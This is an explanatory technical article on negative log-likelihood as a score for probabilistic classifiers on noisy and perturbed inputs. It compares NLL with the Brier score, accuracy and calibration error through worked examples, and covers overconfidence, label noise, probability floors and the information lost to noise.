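# Negative log-likelihood as a score for probabilistic predictions on noisy and perturbed inputs

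## What negative log-likelihood measures

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a score for probabilistic predictions. For a single test case, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and the score on a test set is the mean over cases. Lower is better. Machine-learning practitioners also call it log loss or cross-entropy, and they train most neural-network classifiers by minimising it. Statisticians call it the logarithmic score, and meteorologists call it the ignorance score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) mentions that the public forecasting site Metaculus also grades its users with it, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, a squared error.

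Researchers often report NLL to show how well a model performs on degraded inputs, such as a grainy photograph, a table with measurement errors or a sentence with typos. Accuracy measures how often the model still picks the right answer. NLL also depends on the probabilities the model assigns, so it distinguishes a model that becomes less certain as the photograph gets worse from one that stays 99% confident in wrong answers.

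### One prediction, then a test set

A point prediction is a single best guess. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, argue for predicting a whole probability distribution instead, because it carries more information and supports better decisions under uncertainty. For a classifier with K classes, the distribution is a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to one. Write p(k | x) for the probability that the model gives to class k on input x. If the true class is y, the NLL of that case is −ln p(y | x), and over n test cases

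NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The likelihood of a test set of independent cases is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the true answers. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign makes the result a loss, so lower is better. Some authors leave out the minus sign and treat the score as a reward, so numbers from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same sign convention.

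Take a model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and three test cases:

| Case | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truth | NLL of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | cat | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | dog | −ln 0.5 = 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | fox | −ln 0.1 = 2.303 |

The three values add up to 3.352, so the mean is 1.117. The third case, where the model favoured the wrong animal, accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

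The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits, so the example comes to 1.612 bits. The choice of base doesn't affect which model scores better. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains bits using a weather forecaster. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/2 learns one bit from seeing the weather, whether or not it rains. One who gives it 1/4 learns two bits if it rains and about 0.415 bits if it stays dry. The score is the amount the forecaster learns from the outcome, so better forecasters have lower scores.

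Language-model papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the NLL in nats (or 2 raised to the NLL in bits). Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same score. Here it is e^1.117, or about 3.06. Its inverse, 0.327, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct outcomes.

An NLL needs reference values beside it. A model that always puts probability 1 on the truth scores 0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over K classes scores ln K on every case, which is 0.693 for two classes, 1.099 for three, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. The animal classifier got two out of three photographs right, but its perplexity of just above 3 ought to look suspicious because it is slightly worse than that of a uniform guess over three classes. NLL has no upper limit, since a model that puts probability 0 on the truth scores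 infinity.

When classes are unequal, ln K is too easy a benchmark. A model that ignores its input can do better by predicting the frequency of each class, and its NLL is then the entropy of those frequencies, −Σₖ fₖ ln fₖ, where fₖ is the share of test cases in class k. Suppose 95% of card payments are legitimate and 5% are fraudulent. Predicting those shares for every payment gives an NLL of 0.199 nats. A fraud detector with an NLL of 0.25 does worse than this constant prediction, even though it does much better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Meteorologists call the constant prediction the climatological forecast. Its entropy is the "uncertainty" term in the decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel review, and it measures how hard the forecasting problem is in general.

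### Why the true probabilities score best

Suppose that on some input the classes really occur with probabilities q₁, …, q_K, while the model states p₁, …, p_K. The expected NLL is −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ. Adding and subtracting Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ splits it in two:

−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ + Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ).

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the truth, H(q). It does not depend on p, so the model cannot change it. It is the expected NLL of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities but not which class will occur. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from truth to prediction, KL(q ‖ p), which is the amount that predicting p instead of q adds to the expected NLL.

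The divergence is never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = pₖ/qₖ, multiplying by qₖ and summing over the classes that can occur gives −KL(q ‖ p) ≤ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ). The right-hand side is at most zero because, over those classes, the q's sum to one and the p's sum to at most one. The divergence is zero only if pₖ = qₖ for every class. StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs, proves the same result for densities using Jensen's inequality.

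A model minimises its expected NLL if and only if it predicts the true probabilities. A score with this property is strictly proper. If the true probabilities minimise the expected score but other predictions can tie with them, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.898 nats. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an expected NLL of 0.898. A second model, which predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), has an expected NLL of 1.003, and the difference of 0.105 is its divergence from the true distribution. Both models rank the same class first and are right 60% of the time. The true probabilities are guaranteed to give the lowest NLL only on average. When the first class occurs, the second model scores 0.223 and the first model scores 0.511, so the second, overconfident model can easily get the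 lower NLL on a handful of test cases.

A test set contains many inputs, each with its own q, and the identity still holds when averaged over them. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that, under a strictly proper score, the expected loss over inputs and outcomes is smallest when the prediction matches the true conditional distribution for almost every input. The entropy term is the same for all models tested on the same inputs, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted, leaving only the difference in divergence. A single NLL combines entropy and divergence, both of which noise can raise, and without knowing q we cannot tell how much of the score comes from the model's error.

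The idea of paying forecasters so that they do best by reporting their true beliefs dates from the early 1950s. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the quadratic score in 1950. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed the logarithmic score in a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published the following year. The abstract of the later reprint, *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), describes a method for "encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates" and mentions a connection with information theory.

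The general theory is in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose journal version of 2007 became the standard reference. Building on earlier work by John McCarthy and Leonard Savage, they prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a score for K classes is strictly proper exactly when it derives from a strictly convex function G of the stated probabilities:

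S(p, i) = G(p) + Gᵢ′(p) − Σₖ pₖ Gₖ′(p).

Here i is the class that occurred, Gₖ′ is the slope of G in the direction of pₖ, and S is a reward. If G(p) = Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, the negative of Shannon entropy, then Gₖ′ = ln pₖ + 1 and the formula reduces to ln pᵢ, the logarithmic score. Choosing G(p) = Σₖ pₖ² − 1 instead gives the Brier score. Infinitely many such functions exist, and hence infinitely many strictly proper scores, so strict propriety alone is not a reason to choose NLL.

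Gneiting and Raftery also warn that using reference values like those above to compute a "skill score" generally gives an improper score, even when the underlying score is proper. Skill scores, which weather services use, measure how far a forecast moves from the reference forecast's score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the whole distance. Subtracting the reference model's score case by case keeps a proper score proper, because the model under test cannot influence the amount subtracted.

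### Only the probability of what happened counts

Locality sets NLL apart. The score for a case depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, not on how it spread the rest over the other classes. In case 1 of the example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) both score 0.357. With more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score with this property, up to changes of scale and added terms that do not depend on the prediction.

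The usual citation for the theorem is Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a paper about how to design experiments. McCutcheon traces the version for a finite number of outcomes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and gives a proof of a few lines. Let the penalty be f(p), some differentiable function of the probability p on the class that occurred. With three classes and true probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, the expected penalty is

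q₁ f(p₁) + q₂ f(p₂) + q₃ f(1 − p₁ − p₂).

If the score is proper, the expected score has its minimum at p = q, so its derivatives vanish there. That gives q₁ f′(q₁) = q₂ f′(q₂) = q₃ f′(q₃). Since the q's can be any positive numbers that sum to one, x f′(x) must be the same for every x between 0 and 1, so f(x) must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon also shows that the result holds without assuming that f is differentiable. The theorem needs a third outcome because with two classes the condition is only q f′(q) = (1 − q) f′(1 − q), which the squared error (1 − x)² also satisfies. With two classes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score is local.

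McCutcheon argues that locality is a virtue, using an example with a coin and a die, both possibly biased. Someone tosses the coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. NLL gives Amy and Beatrice the same score. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives Amy 0.14 and Beatrice 0.135, so Amy scores worse only because of her prediction about the unrolled die.

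Du (2020) adds in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that locality makes differences in score easy to interpret. If one model assigns the outcome r times the probability that another does, its score is always log₂ r bits lower. The gap of 0.105 nats in the earlier example means that the honest model assigned the true outcome about 1.11 times as much probability, in the geometric mean. Du recommends including the logarithmic score in every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts.

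Negative log-likelihood is also easier to compute for text than scores such as squared error. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce V^T different sequences of length T, which is too many to sum a squared error over. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a local score, such as negative log-likelihood, needs only the probability of the sequence that occurred. The paper applies non-local scores one token at a time to avoid summing over all sequences.

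The case against locality is that some wrong answers are better than others. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, point out that classifying a golden retriever as a Labrador is a different kind of mistake from classifying it as an elephant. NLL gives both mistakes the same score if the probability on the right breed is the same. According to Gneiting and Raftery, atmospheric scientists have long preferred scores that give credit for near misses. The objection seems right where classes have a natural order or hierarchy that the user cares about, but it has little force where classes are just labels.

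### Accuracy, Brier score, calibration and ECE

Papers on noisy inputs rarely report NLL by itself. The usual companions measure related things, and they can disagree with it.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class with the highest probability is the true one:

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₖ p(k | xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery treat it as the zero-one score, with the credit shared out when several classes tie for first place, and note that it is proper but not strictly proper. Stating the true probabilities does maximise expected accuracy, but so does any other list with the same class on top. A model can therefore go from 51% to 99.9% certain on every case without moving its accuracy at all.

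The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (p(k | xᵢ) − 1[yᵢ = k])².

In this form the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. For two classes, many authors count only one of the two equal terms, which halves every value, so a reported Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. The score is strictly proper, but because it has a ceiling, it barely distinguishes a probability of 0.01 on the true class from one of 0.0001. It is also not local, meaning that it depends on the probabilities given to the other classes, so it has the problem described in the example of Amy's die.

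Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Full calibration requires that, among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities p, each class k occurs with frequency pₖ. Most papers on classifiers check a weaker condition that uses only the confidence, which is the probability of the top-ranked class. Among cases with confidence c, a share c should be correct. Neither condition tests whether the model can tell inputs apart. The climatological forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every input the same probabilities, so it is useless for deciding which card payment to block.

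Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the weaker version. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper score because, like calibration itself, it doesn't measure whether predictions distinguish between inputs. A model can reach an ECE of zero by predicting the class frequencies for every input. ECE also uses only the highest predicted probability for each input, and its value depends on the choice of bins.

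Here are all four measures on the three animal photographs, with the uniform guess for comparison:

| Measure | Example model | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 33% |
| Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| NLL (nats) | 1.117 | 1.099 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.467 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin | 0.067 | 0 |

Accuracy and the Brier score favour the model, while NLL and ECE favour the guess. Going from ten bins to one cuts the model's ECE by a factor of seven. Three cases are too few to judge a classifier, but the small sample does not explain the disagreement between the Brier score and NLL. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with infinite data. These scores are only guaranteed to agree that a model with the true probabilities beats all others. Models are normally imperfect on noisy inputs, so the result of a comparison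 depends partly on the score, which must suit how the probabilities will be used.

### Noise in inputs, noise in labels, and deliberate perturbation

The formula for NLL has two places where data enter, xᵢ and yᵢ, and noise can get into either.

Input noise changes x but not the correct answer. A clerk might mistype an age, or a camera sensor might add grain to a photograph of a fox taken in poor light. The photograph still shows a fox, but the model has less information for identifying it.

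Label noise changes y, as when an annotator mislabels a clean photograph as "dog". Because NLL is strictly proper, its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the distribution of the recorded labels, errors included. If annotators flip one label in ten at random in a two-class task with otherwise clear-cut answers, the lowest possible expected NLL is 0.325, achieved by a model that puts 0.9 on the correct class. A model that puts 0.999 on the correct class every time gets 0.692, almost the same as the 0.693 it would get by putting 0.5 on each class. A high NLL can therefore come from bad labels, in which case making the model more robust to noisy inputs will not lower it.

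A tester can deliberately perturb a clean input by blurring a photograph by a set amount, adding random numbers to a column, or swapping letters in a sentence. This imitates input noise, but the tester has both versions and knows how strong the change was. The method assumes that the original label still fits the altered input. A mildly blurred photograph of a fox still shows a fox, but deleting the word "not" from a film review may reverse its meaning, and the apparent input noise is then label noise. In adversarial perturbation, the tester searches for the change that most worsens a particular model's predictions. The resulting NLL describes a worst case for that model, which may be far from its average NLL under random noise of the same size.

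## Why confident errors dominate the score

A classifier makes more mistakes on noisy inputs. How far its NLL rises depends mostly on the probability p it gave the right answer when it was wrong, because the penalty −ln p has no upper limit.

### The penalty curve

The slope of −ln p is −1/p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class, so the same drop in p raises the score more when p is already small. A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 adds 0.020 nats, while a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.693. Each tenfold reduction in p adds ln 10, or 2.303 nats, however small p already was.

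The Brier penalty levels off instead. The two-class Brier scores below are halved, so the score for a single case is (1 − p)² and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Probability given to the truth | NLL of the case | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.810 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 1.000 |

### Two models ranked in opposite orders

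Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on a two-class task and always has a confidence of 0.9. Model B is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.999. Their scores are

A: 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats,
B: 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 6.908 = 0.346 nats.

A has the better NLL, but B has the better Brier score, 0.050 against 0.090. B is wrong in 5% of its cases, and those cases contribute 99.7% of its NLL.

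If B's confidence rises to 0.999999, it gives the true class a probability of only 0.000001 when it is wrong. Its NLL doubles to 0.691, about the same as if it always gave each of the two classes 0.5, while its accuracy stays at 95% and its Brier score at 0.050.

B is more accurate than A but overconfident. With a stated confidence of 0.95, its NLL would be 0.199. Stating 0.999 instead raises its NLL by 0.148 nats but its Brier score by only 0.0024. B could state a confidence as high as about 0.998 and still have a lower NLL than A. B is the better choice for someone who only needs a class label, but anyone relying on its stated error probability of one in a thousand should know that it errs fifty times as often.

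Such reversals also occur with real models. In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) studied methods that condense a large ensemble of decision trees into a short list of if-then rules, each with a probability attached. More than 70% of the rules from one existing method, RuleCOSI+, have a probability of exactly 1, often because the few training cases they cover all belong to one class. Averaged over 23 datasets, with random forests as the ensembles, RuleCOSI+ had a worse NLL than a rival method, DefragTrees (1.900 against 0.656), but a better Brier score (0.228 against 0.351, on the 0-to-2 scale). RuleCOSI+ was also a much better classifier, with a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally) of 0.834 against 0.545. Obregon's own method, RCProb, replaces the extreme probabilities with smoothed ones. It cut the NLL to 0.443, while its Brier score of 0.210 did not differ significantly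 from that of RuleCOSI+.

The average NLL can therefore be far above the score of a uniform guess. For example, a click-prediction model discussed later had an NLL of 7.479.

### Overstating and understating confidence

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that overconfidence worsens expected NLL more than an equal amount of underconfidence does. Suppose the more likely of two outcomes has true probability q, and one forecaster states q + g while another states q − g, where 0 < g < 1 − q. The forecaster who states q − g always has the better expected NLL, although both have the same expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + g².

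With q = 0.9, the errors add the following amounts to the expected scores:

| Stated probability | Error | Added NLL | Added Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.011 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.021 | 0.0025 |
| 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.031 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | +0.09 | 0.144 | 0.0081 |

Overstating a high probability raises the expected NLL more than understating it by the same amount, because overstatement reduces the already small probability left for the unlikely outcome. If the true probability is 0.9, stating 0.99 leaves the unlikely outcome with a tenth of its proper probability, while stating 0.81 nearly doubles it. In Machete's derivation, the expected NLL changes with the stated probability s at the rate (s − q)/(s(1 − s)), where q is the true probability. Equal errors in either direction give numerators of equal size, but the denominator shrinks toward zero as s approaches 1.

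A cautious forecast can score better than an overconfident one even when its error is somewhat larger. If the true probability is 0.9, stating 0.83 adds 0.0198 nats to the expected negative log-likelihood, slightly less than the 0.0207 from stating 0.95, although 0.83 is further from the truth and has the worse Brier score.

Whether NLL favors vaguer or more confident predictions depends on how errors are measured. Machete's result, that it favors vaguer ones, compares errors in probability. A classifier's logits work on the scale of log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where the asymmetry reverses. If the true probability is 0.9, raising the predicted log-odds by 1 gives 0.961 and adds 0.035 nats to the expected NLL, while lowering them by 1 gives 0.768 and adds 0.059. Near-certain predictions receive a large penalty because they are far from the true probability in log-odds.

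### The dispute over an unbounded score

The economist Reinhard Selten criticised the logarithmic score for being unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the predicted distribution, according to Shao and colleagues' summary of his 1998 paper, *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². These differ by less than one in a million, and it would take an enormous test set to tell which is closer to the truth. But if the event happens once, their scores for that case differ by 13.8 nats.

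*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) describes neutrality, a property Selten also asked for. The expected loss added by stating r when p is true should equal that added by stating p when r is true. Selten proved that only the quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to scaling, has this property. NLL lacks it because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Under NLL, calling a fair coin certain to land heads adds an infinite expected loss, but calling a certain event a fair coin toss adds only 0.693 nats. Under squared error, both mistakes add 0.25.

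In a related complaint, machine-learning researchers Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that NLL "can over-emphasize tail probabilities". They cited *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006), a chapter about a competition in probabilistic prediction. The warning now also appears in the documentation for the Lightning UQ Box software, in *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*.

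Defenders of NLL reply that false certainty should be penalised heavily. Bickel points out that the logarithmic score is the only one consistent with the use of Bayes factors, the ratios by which data change the relative odds of two hypotheses. If model A's total NLL on a test set is d nats lower than model B's, the data multiply the odds in favour of A by e^d. An infinite NLL means that the model gave probability 0 to something that happened, so the model is false as stated and no later success can repair it. This argument also makes neutrality less attractive, because a neutral score equally penalises certainty about a fair coin toss and even odds on a sure thing, though the first is the worse mistake.

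The defenders' other argument is locality. With three or more outcomes, a forecaster can give the correct answer more probability than a rival does and still get a worse Brier score. Suppose one student gives the four options of an exam question probabilities of 0.40, 0.60, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.34, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22. If the first option is correct, the first student's Brier score (from 0, the best, to 2) is 0.720 and the second student's is 0.581. Bickel expects students to find that unfair. Du shows that under the common non-local scores, a forecast can give the outcome r times as much probability as another forecast does and still score worse, however large r is.

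The choice between the quadratic and logarithmic rules matters more often for some forecasters than for others. Bickel analysed five years of a Stanford midterm in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four options per question. The rank correlation between total scores under the two rules was 0.991. Bickel also reports an earlier experiment on stock prices with 72 participants, where the correlation ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 across sessions. The Stanford students knew that the logarithmic rule would decide their marks, so they had a good reason to avoid probabilities near zero. A network that learned its confidence on clean photographs has no comparable safeguard against assigning such probabilities when it receives corrupted ones.

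Negative log-likelihood's sensitivity to extreme probabilities is useful when somebody will act on a stated near-certainty, because a bounded score limits the penalty for the failure that matters most to them. If nobody will act on the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the score depends heavily on an irrelevant distinction. Wrong labels strengthen the critics' case, because an annotator's mistake can result in a very large penalty for a confident prediction that was correct.

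### Which uses favour which score

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the Brier score and NLL exactly into the costs of decisions. Suppose a user acts whenever the predicted probability of an event exceeds a threshold t. Failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − t, and acting when it does not happen costs t. Both scores are weighted sums of these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, while NLL gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 1,001 at t = 0.001. If the event happens after a prediction of p, the user fails to act at thresholds above p, and the weighted sum of the costs is the integral of 1/t from p to 1, which is −ln p.

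NLL suits users who act on very small or very large probabilities, such as an operator who shuts down a plant when the risk reaches one in a thousand. The Brier score suits a group of users whose probability thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an event with a true probability of 0.001. This is comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 0.003 on average, or any other forecast above 0.002, because it is closer to the true probability in absolute terms. Under NLL, the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected score, while the expected score of 0.003 is only 0.0009 nats worse than that of the true probability. Serafini and colleagues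 suggest the logarithmic score where a forecast triggers public alarms and overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

Some seismologists had also tried a third option, a bounded score called the "parimutuel gambling score", in which forecasters bet against one another and share the stakes. They adopted it partly because likelihood-based comparisons can hinge on a few surprising earthquakes. Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is improper with three or more forecasters. It is proper with only two, but it can again reward false certainty if the tester uses it to compare several models through a common reference. For example, when the true probability is 0.001 and the reference model's forecast is 0.004, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than a forecast of 0.001.

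The Brier score is more practical than NLL when forecasters can answer 0 or 1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it for Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models state probabilities for real events before they happen. The dataset covered 72,136 yes-or-no questions, and under NLL a single answer of 0 to a question that resolved as yes would have made a model's average infinite.

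The Brier score, which is bounded, is also easier to estimate than NLL when a commercial service hides its model's probabilities. Plaud and colleagues estimate both scores by asking, once per test case, only whether the hidden probability exceeds a random threshold. This adds variance, which is at most 1/3 per case for the Brier score. For NLL, the added variance is 1/p − 1 − (ln p)², where p is the hidden probability of the true outcome, or about 951 when p is 0.001.

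Reporting both NLL and Brier score takes little extra work when the probabilities are available. The Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), a summer-school competition on wildlife camera photographs, graded entries on NLL, Brier score, ECE, and a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When a model ranks very differently on NLL and Brier score, the reason is usually a few very confident errors, which are worth examining individually.

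### Zero probabilities and rounding

A score can be infinite because the model gives the true class a probability of exactly 0. For example, a decision tree leaf that contains only foxes gives every other animal a probability of 0. Rounding can also make a score infinite. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by computing exp(z_k)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the true class has a logit 120 below the top one, its probability is about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity. In 16-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 17 is enough.

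The remedy is to compute the logarithm directly from the logits and never form the probability. With m as the largest logit,

ln p(y | x) = z_y − m − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m).

The largest term in the sum is exp(0) = 1, so the sum lies between 1 and K and its logarithm is finite. Programming libraries call this function log-softmax. For the logit gap of 120, it gives the correct penalty of 120 nats.

Two-class models can also produce a probability of exactly 0 if the software stores only one class's probability and subtracts it from 1 to get the other. As a 32-bit number, the stored probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17. Saving predictions to four decimal places causes the same problem at much lower log-odds, since 0.00004 becomes 0.0000.

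Many programs avoid infinite scores by setting a floor on the probability they pass to the logarithm. The maximum penalty for a case then depends only on the floor and not on the model. It is 34.5 nats with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ and 16.1 nats with a floor of 10⁻⁷.

The choice of probability floor can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model C is right 98% of the time and always assigns a probability of exactly 1 to its prediction. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, its NLL is 0.02 × 34.5 = 0.691, far worse than model A's 0.325. With a floor of 10⁻⁷, its NLL is 0.322, slightly better than A's.

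The floor stated in a paper may differ from the one used in its code. Obregon gives a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ and works through one test split of 18 patients treated for warts. The published rules gave the true outcome probability 0 for three patients, 0.458 for a fourth, and 1 for the other 14. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ would make the NLL 5.80, but the paper reports 4.649, which matches a floor of 10⁻¹². A floor of 10⁻⁷ would have given 2.73. RCProb scored 0.481 on the same patients, so it still ranks ahead of the published rules with any of these floors, but the choice of floor could change the ranking if the scores were closer.

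### Clipping or mixing

Clipping puts a floor on the probability assigned to the true class. It doesn't change the penalty when that probability is above the floor, but it makes the score improper near the floor. With a floor of 0.01 and an event whose true probability is also 0.01, a forecaster who states 0.01 has an expected penalty of 0.056 nats. A forecaster who states 0 receives the capped penalty of 4.605 nats if the event occurs and none otherwise, so the expected penalty is only 0.046 nats. Stating 0 gives a lower expected penalty than stating the true probability whenever the true probability is below about 2.7 times the floor. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the gain is too small to matter. With two classes, clipping forecasts at both ends, to the range from ε to 1 − ε, removes the incentive to misreport. The score is then proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts below ε receive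 the same score.

The alternative is to mix in a little uniform probability, replacing each p(k | x) by

(1 − ε) p(k | x) + ε/K.

The mixed probabilities still sum to one, and the loss on any case is at most ln(K/ε). Mixing increases the loss on a case by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.010 nats for ε = 0.01.

NLL remains strictly proper if the modeller does the mixing, because the mixed probabilities are then the model's predictions. If the tester mixes every submission before scoring, forecasters do best by adjusting their probabilities in advance to compensate. With two classes, a mixing weight of ε = 0.01 and a true probability of 0.9, the best submission is 0.904. This distortion is small but affects almost every forecast, whereas clipping distorts only those close to the floor.

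Label smoothing, a common training technique, mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the classes, so the model with the lowest expected training loss predicts mixed probabilities. Shao and colleagues show how much its effect depends on the score. In their example with 100 classes and ε = 0.1, a model that ignores the smoothing and predicts a probability of 1 has an infinite expected NLL, while a model that predicts the smoothed probabilities has an expected NLL of 0.778. With a quadratic reward, where higher is better, the two models get 0.802 and 0.812, so training on the squared error does little to discourage extreme probabilities.

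Mixing can also reverse the ranking of A and B. With ε = 0.01, the 99.9999% confident version of B improves from 0.691 to 0.270 nats without any change in its predicted classes, while A stays at 0.325. The modeller should choose ε on held-out data and report it, because someone who has seen the test results could choose a value that makes either model win.

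## Why noise raises the score even for a perfect model

NLL can rise on noisy inputs because they may carry less information about the label, so even a perfect forecaster would be less certain. It can also rise because a model stays as confident as before while being right less often. Better modelling can correct this overconfidence but cannot recover the lost information, so a high NLL on noisy inputs is not in itself evidence of a bad model.

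### An unreliable sensor

Suppose a task has two equally common classes and one input, a sensor reading of 0 or 1 that matches the label 95% of the time. A model that has learned this assigns probability 0.95 to the class the reading indicates. Its NLL is 0.199 nats, and no model can do better with this sensor.

Now a fault flips the reading at random in 20% of cases, whatever the label. A reading matches the label if it was right and stayed as it was, or if it was wrong and flipped, so the model's accuracy is

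0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

The model still receives a 0 or a 1, with no sign of the fault, so it keeps predicting 0.95. Its NLL becomes 0.77 × 0.0513 + 0.23 × 2.996 = 0.729. A forecaster who knew about the fault would predict 0.77 and score 0.539, the best possible result. Of the 0.530 nat rise, 0.341 comes from lost information and 0.189 from unwarranted confidence.

The proportions change with the amount of noise:

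| Readings flipped | Accuracy | Model's NLL | Lowest possible NLL | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.331 | 0.314 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 0.860 | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.059 |
| 20% | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.539 | 0.189 |
| 30% | 0.680 | 0.994 | 0.627 | 0.367 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1.524 | 0.693 | 0.830 |

Lost information accounts for 87% of the rise in NLL when 5% of readings are flipped, but only 37% when 50% are flipped. Its share falls because the lowest possible NLL cannot exceed 0.693, the score for ignoring the sensor and always predicting 0.5, while the model's own NLL keeps growing in proportion to the number of flips.

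### The noise floor

Write X for the clean input, X̃ for the noisy input and Y for the label. The lowest expected NLL that any model can reach on the noisy inputs is the conditional entropy

H(Y | X̃) = −Σ_x̃ p(x̃) Σ_y p(y | x̃) ln p(y | x̃).

This is the entropy of the label once the noisy input is known, averaged over all noisy inputs. A model's expected NLL exceeds this floor by D, the average divergence between the true probabilities and the stated ones. The rise from clean to noisy inputs is therefore

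[H(Y | X̃) − H(Y | X)] + [D_noisy − D_clean].

In the sensor example D_clean is zero, so all of D_noisy counts towards the rise. In other cases the second bracket can be negative. For example, an underconfident model that always predicts 0.77 scores 0.322 on the clean readings and 0.539 on the noisy ones. Its score rises by only 0.217 nats, less than the floor does, because its clean score was already poor. A small rise is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the clean score was also good.

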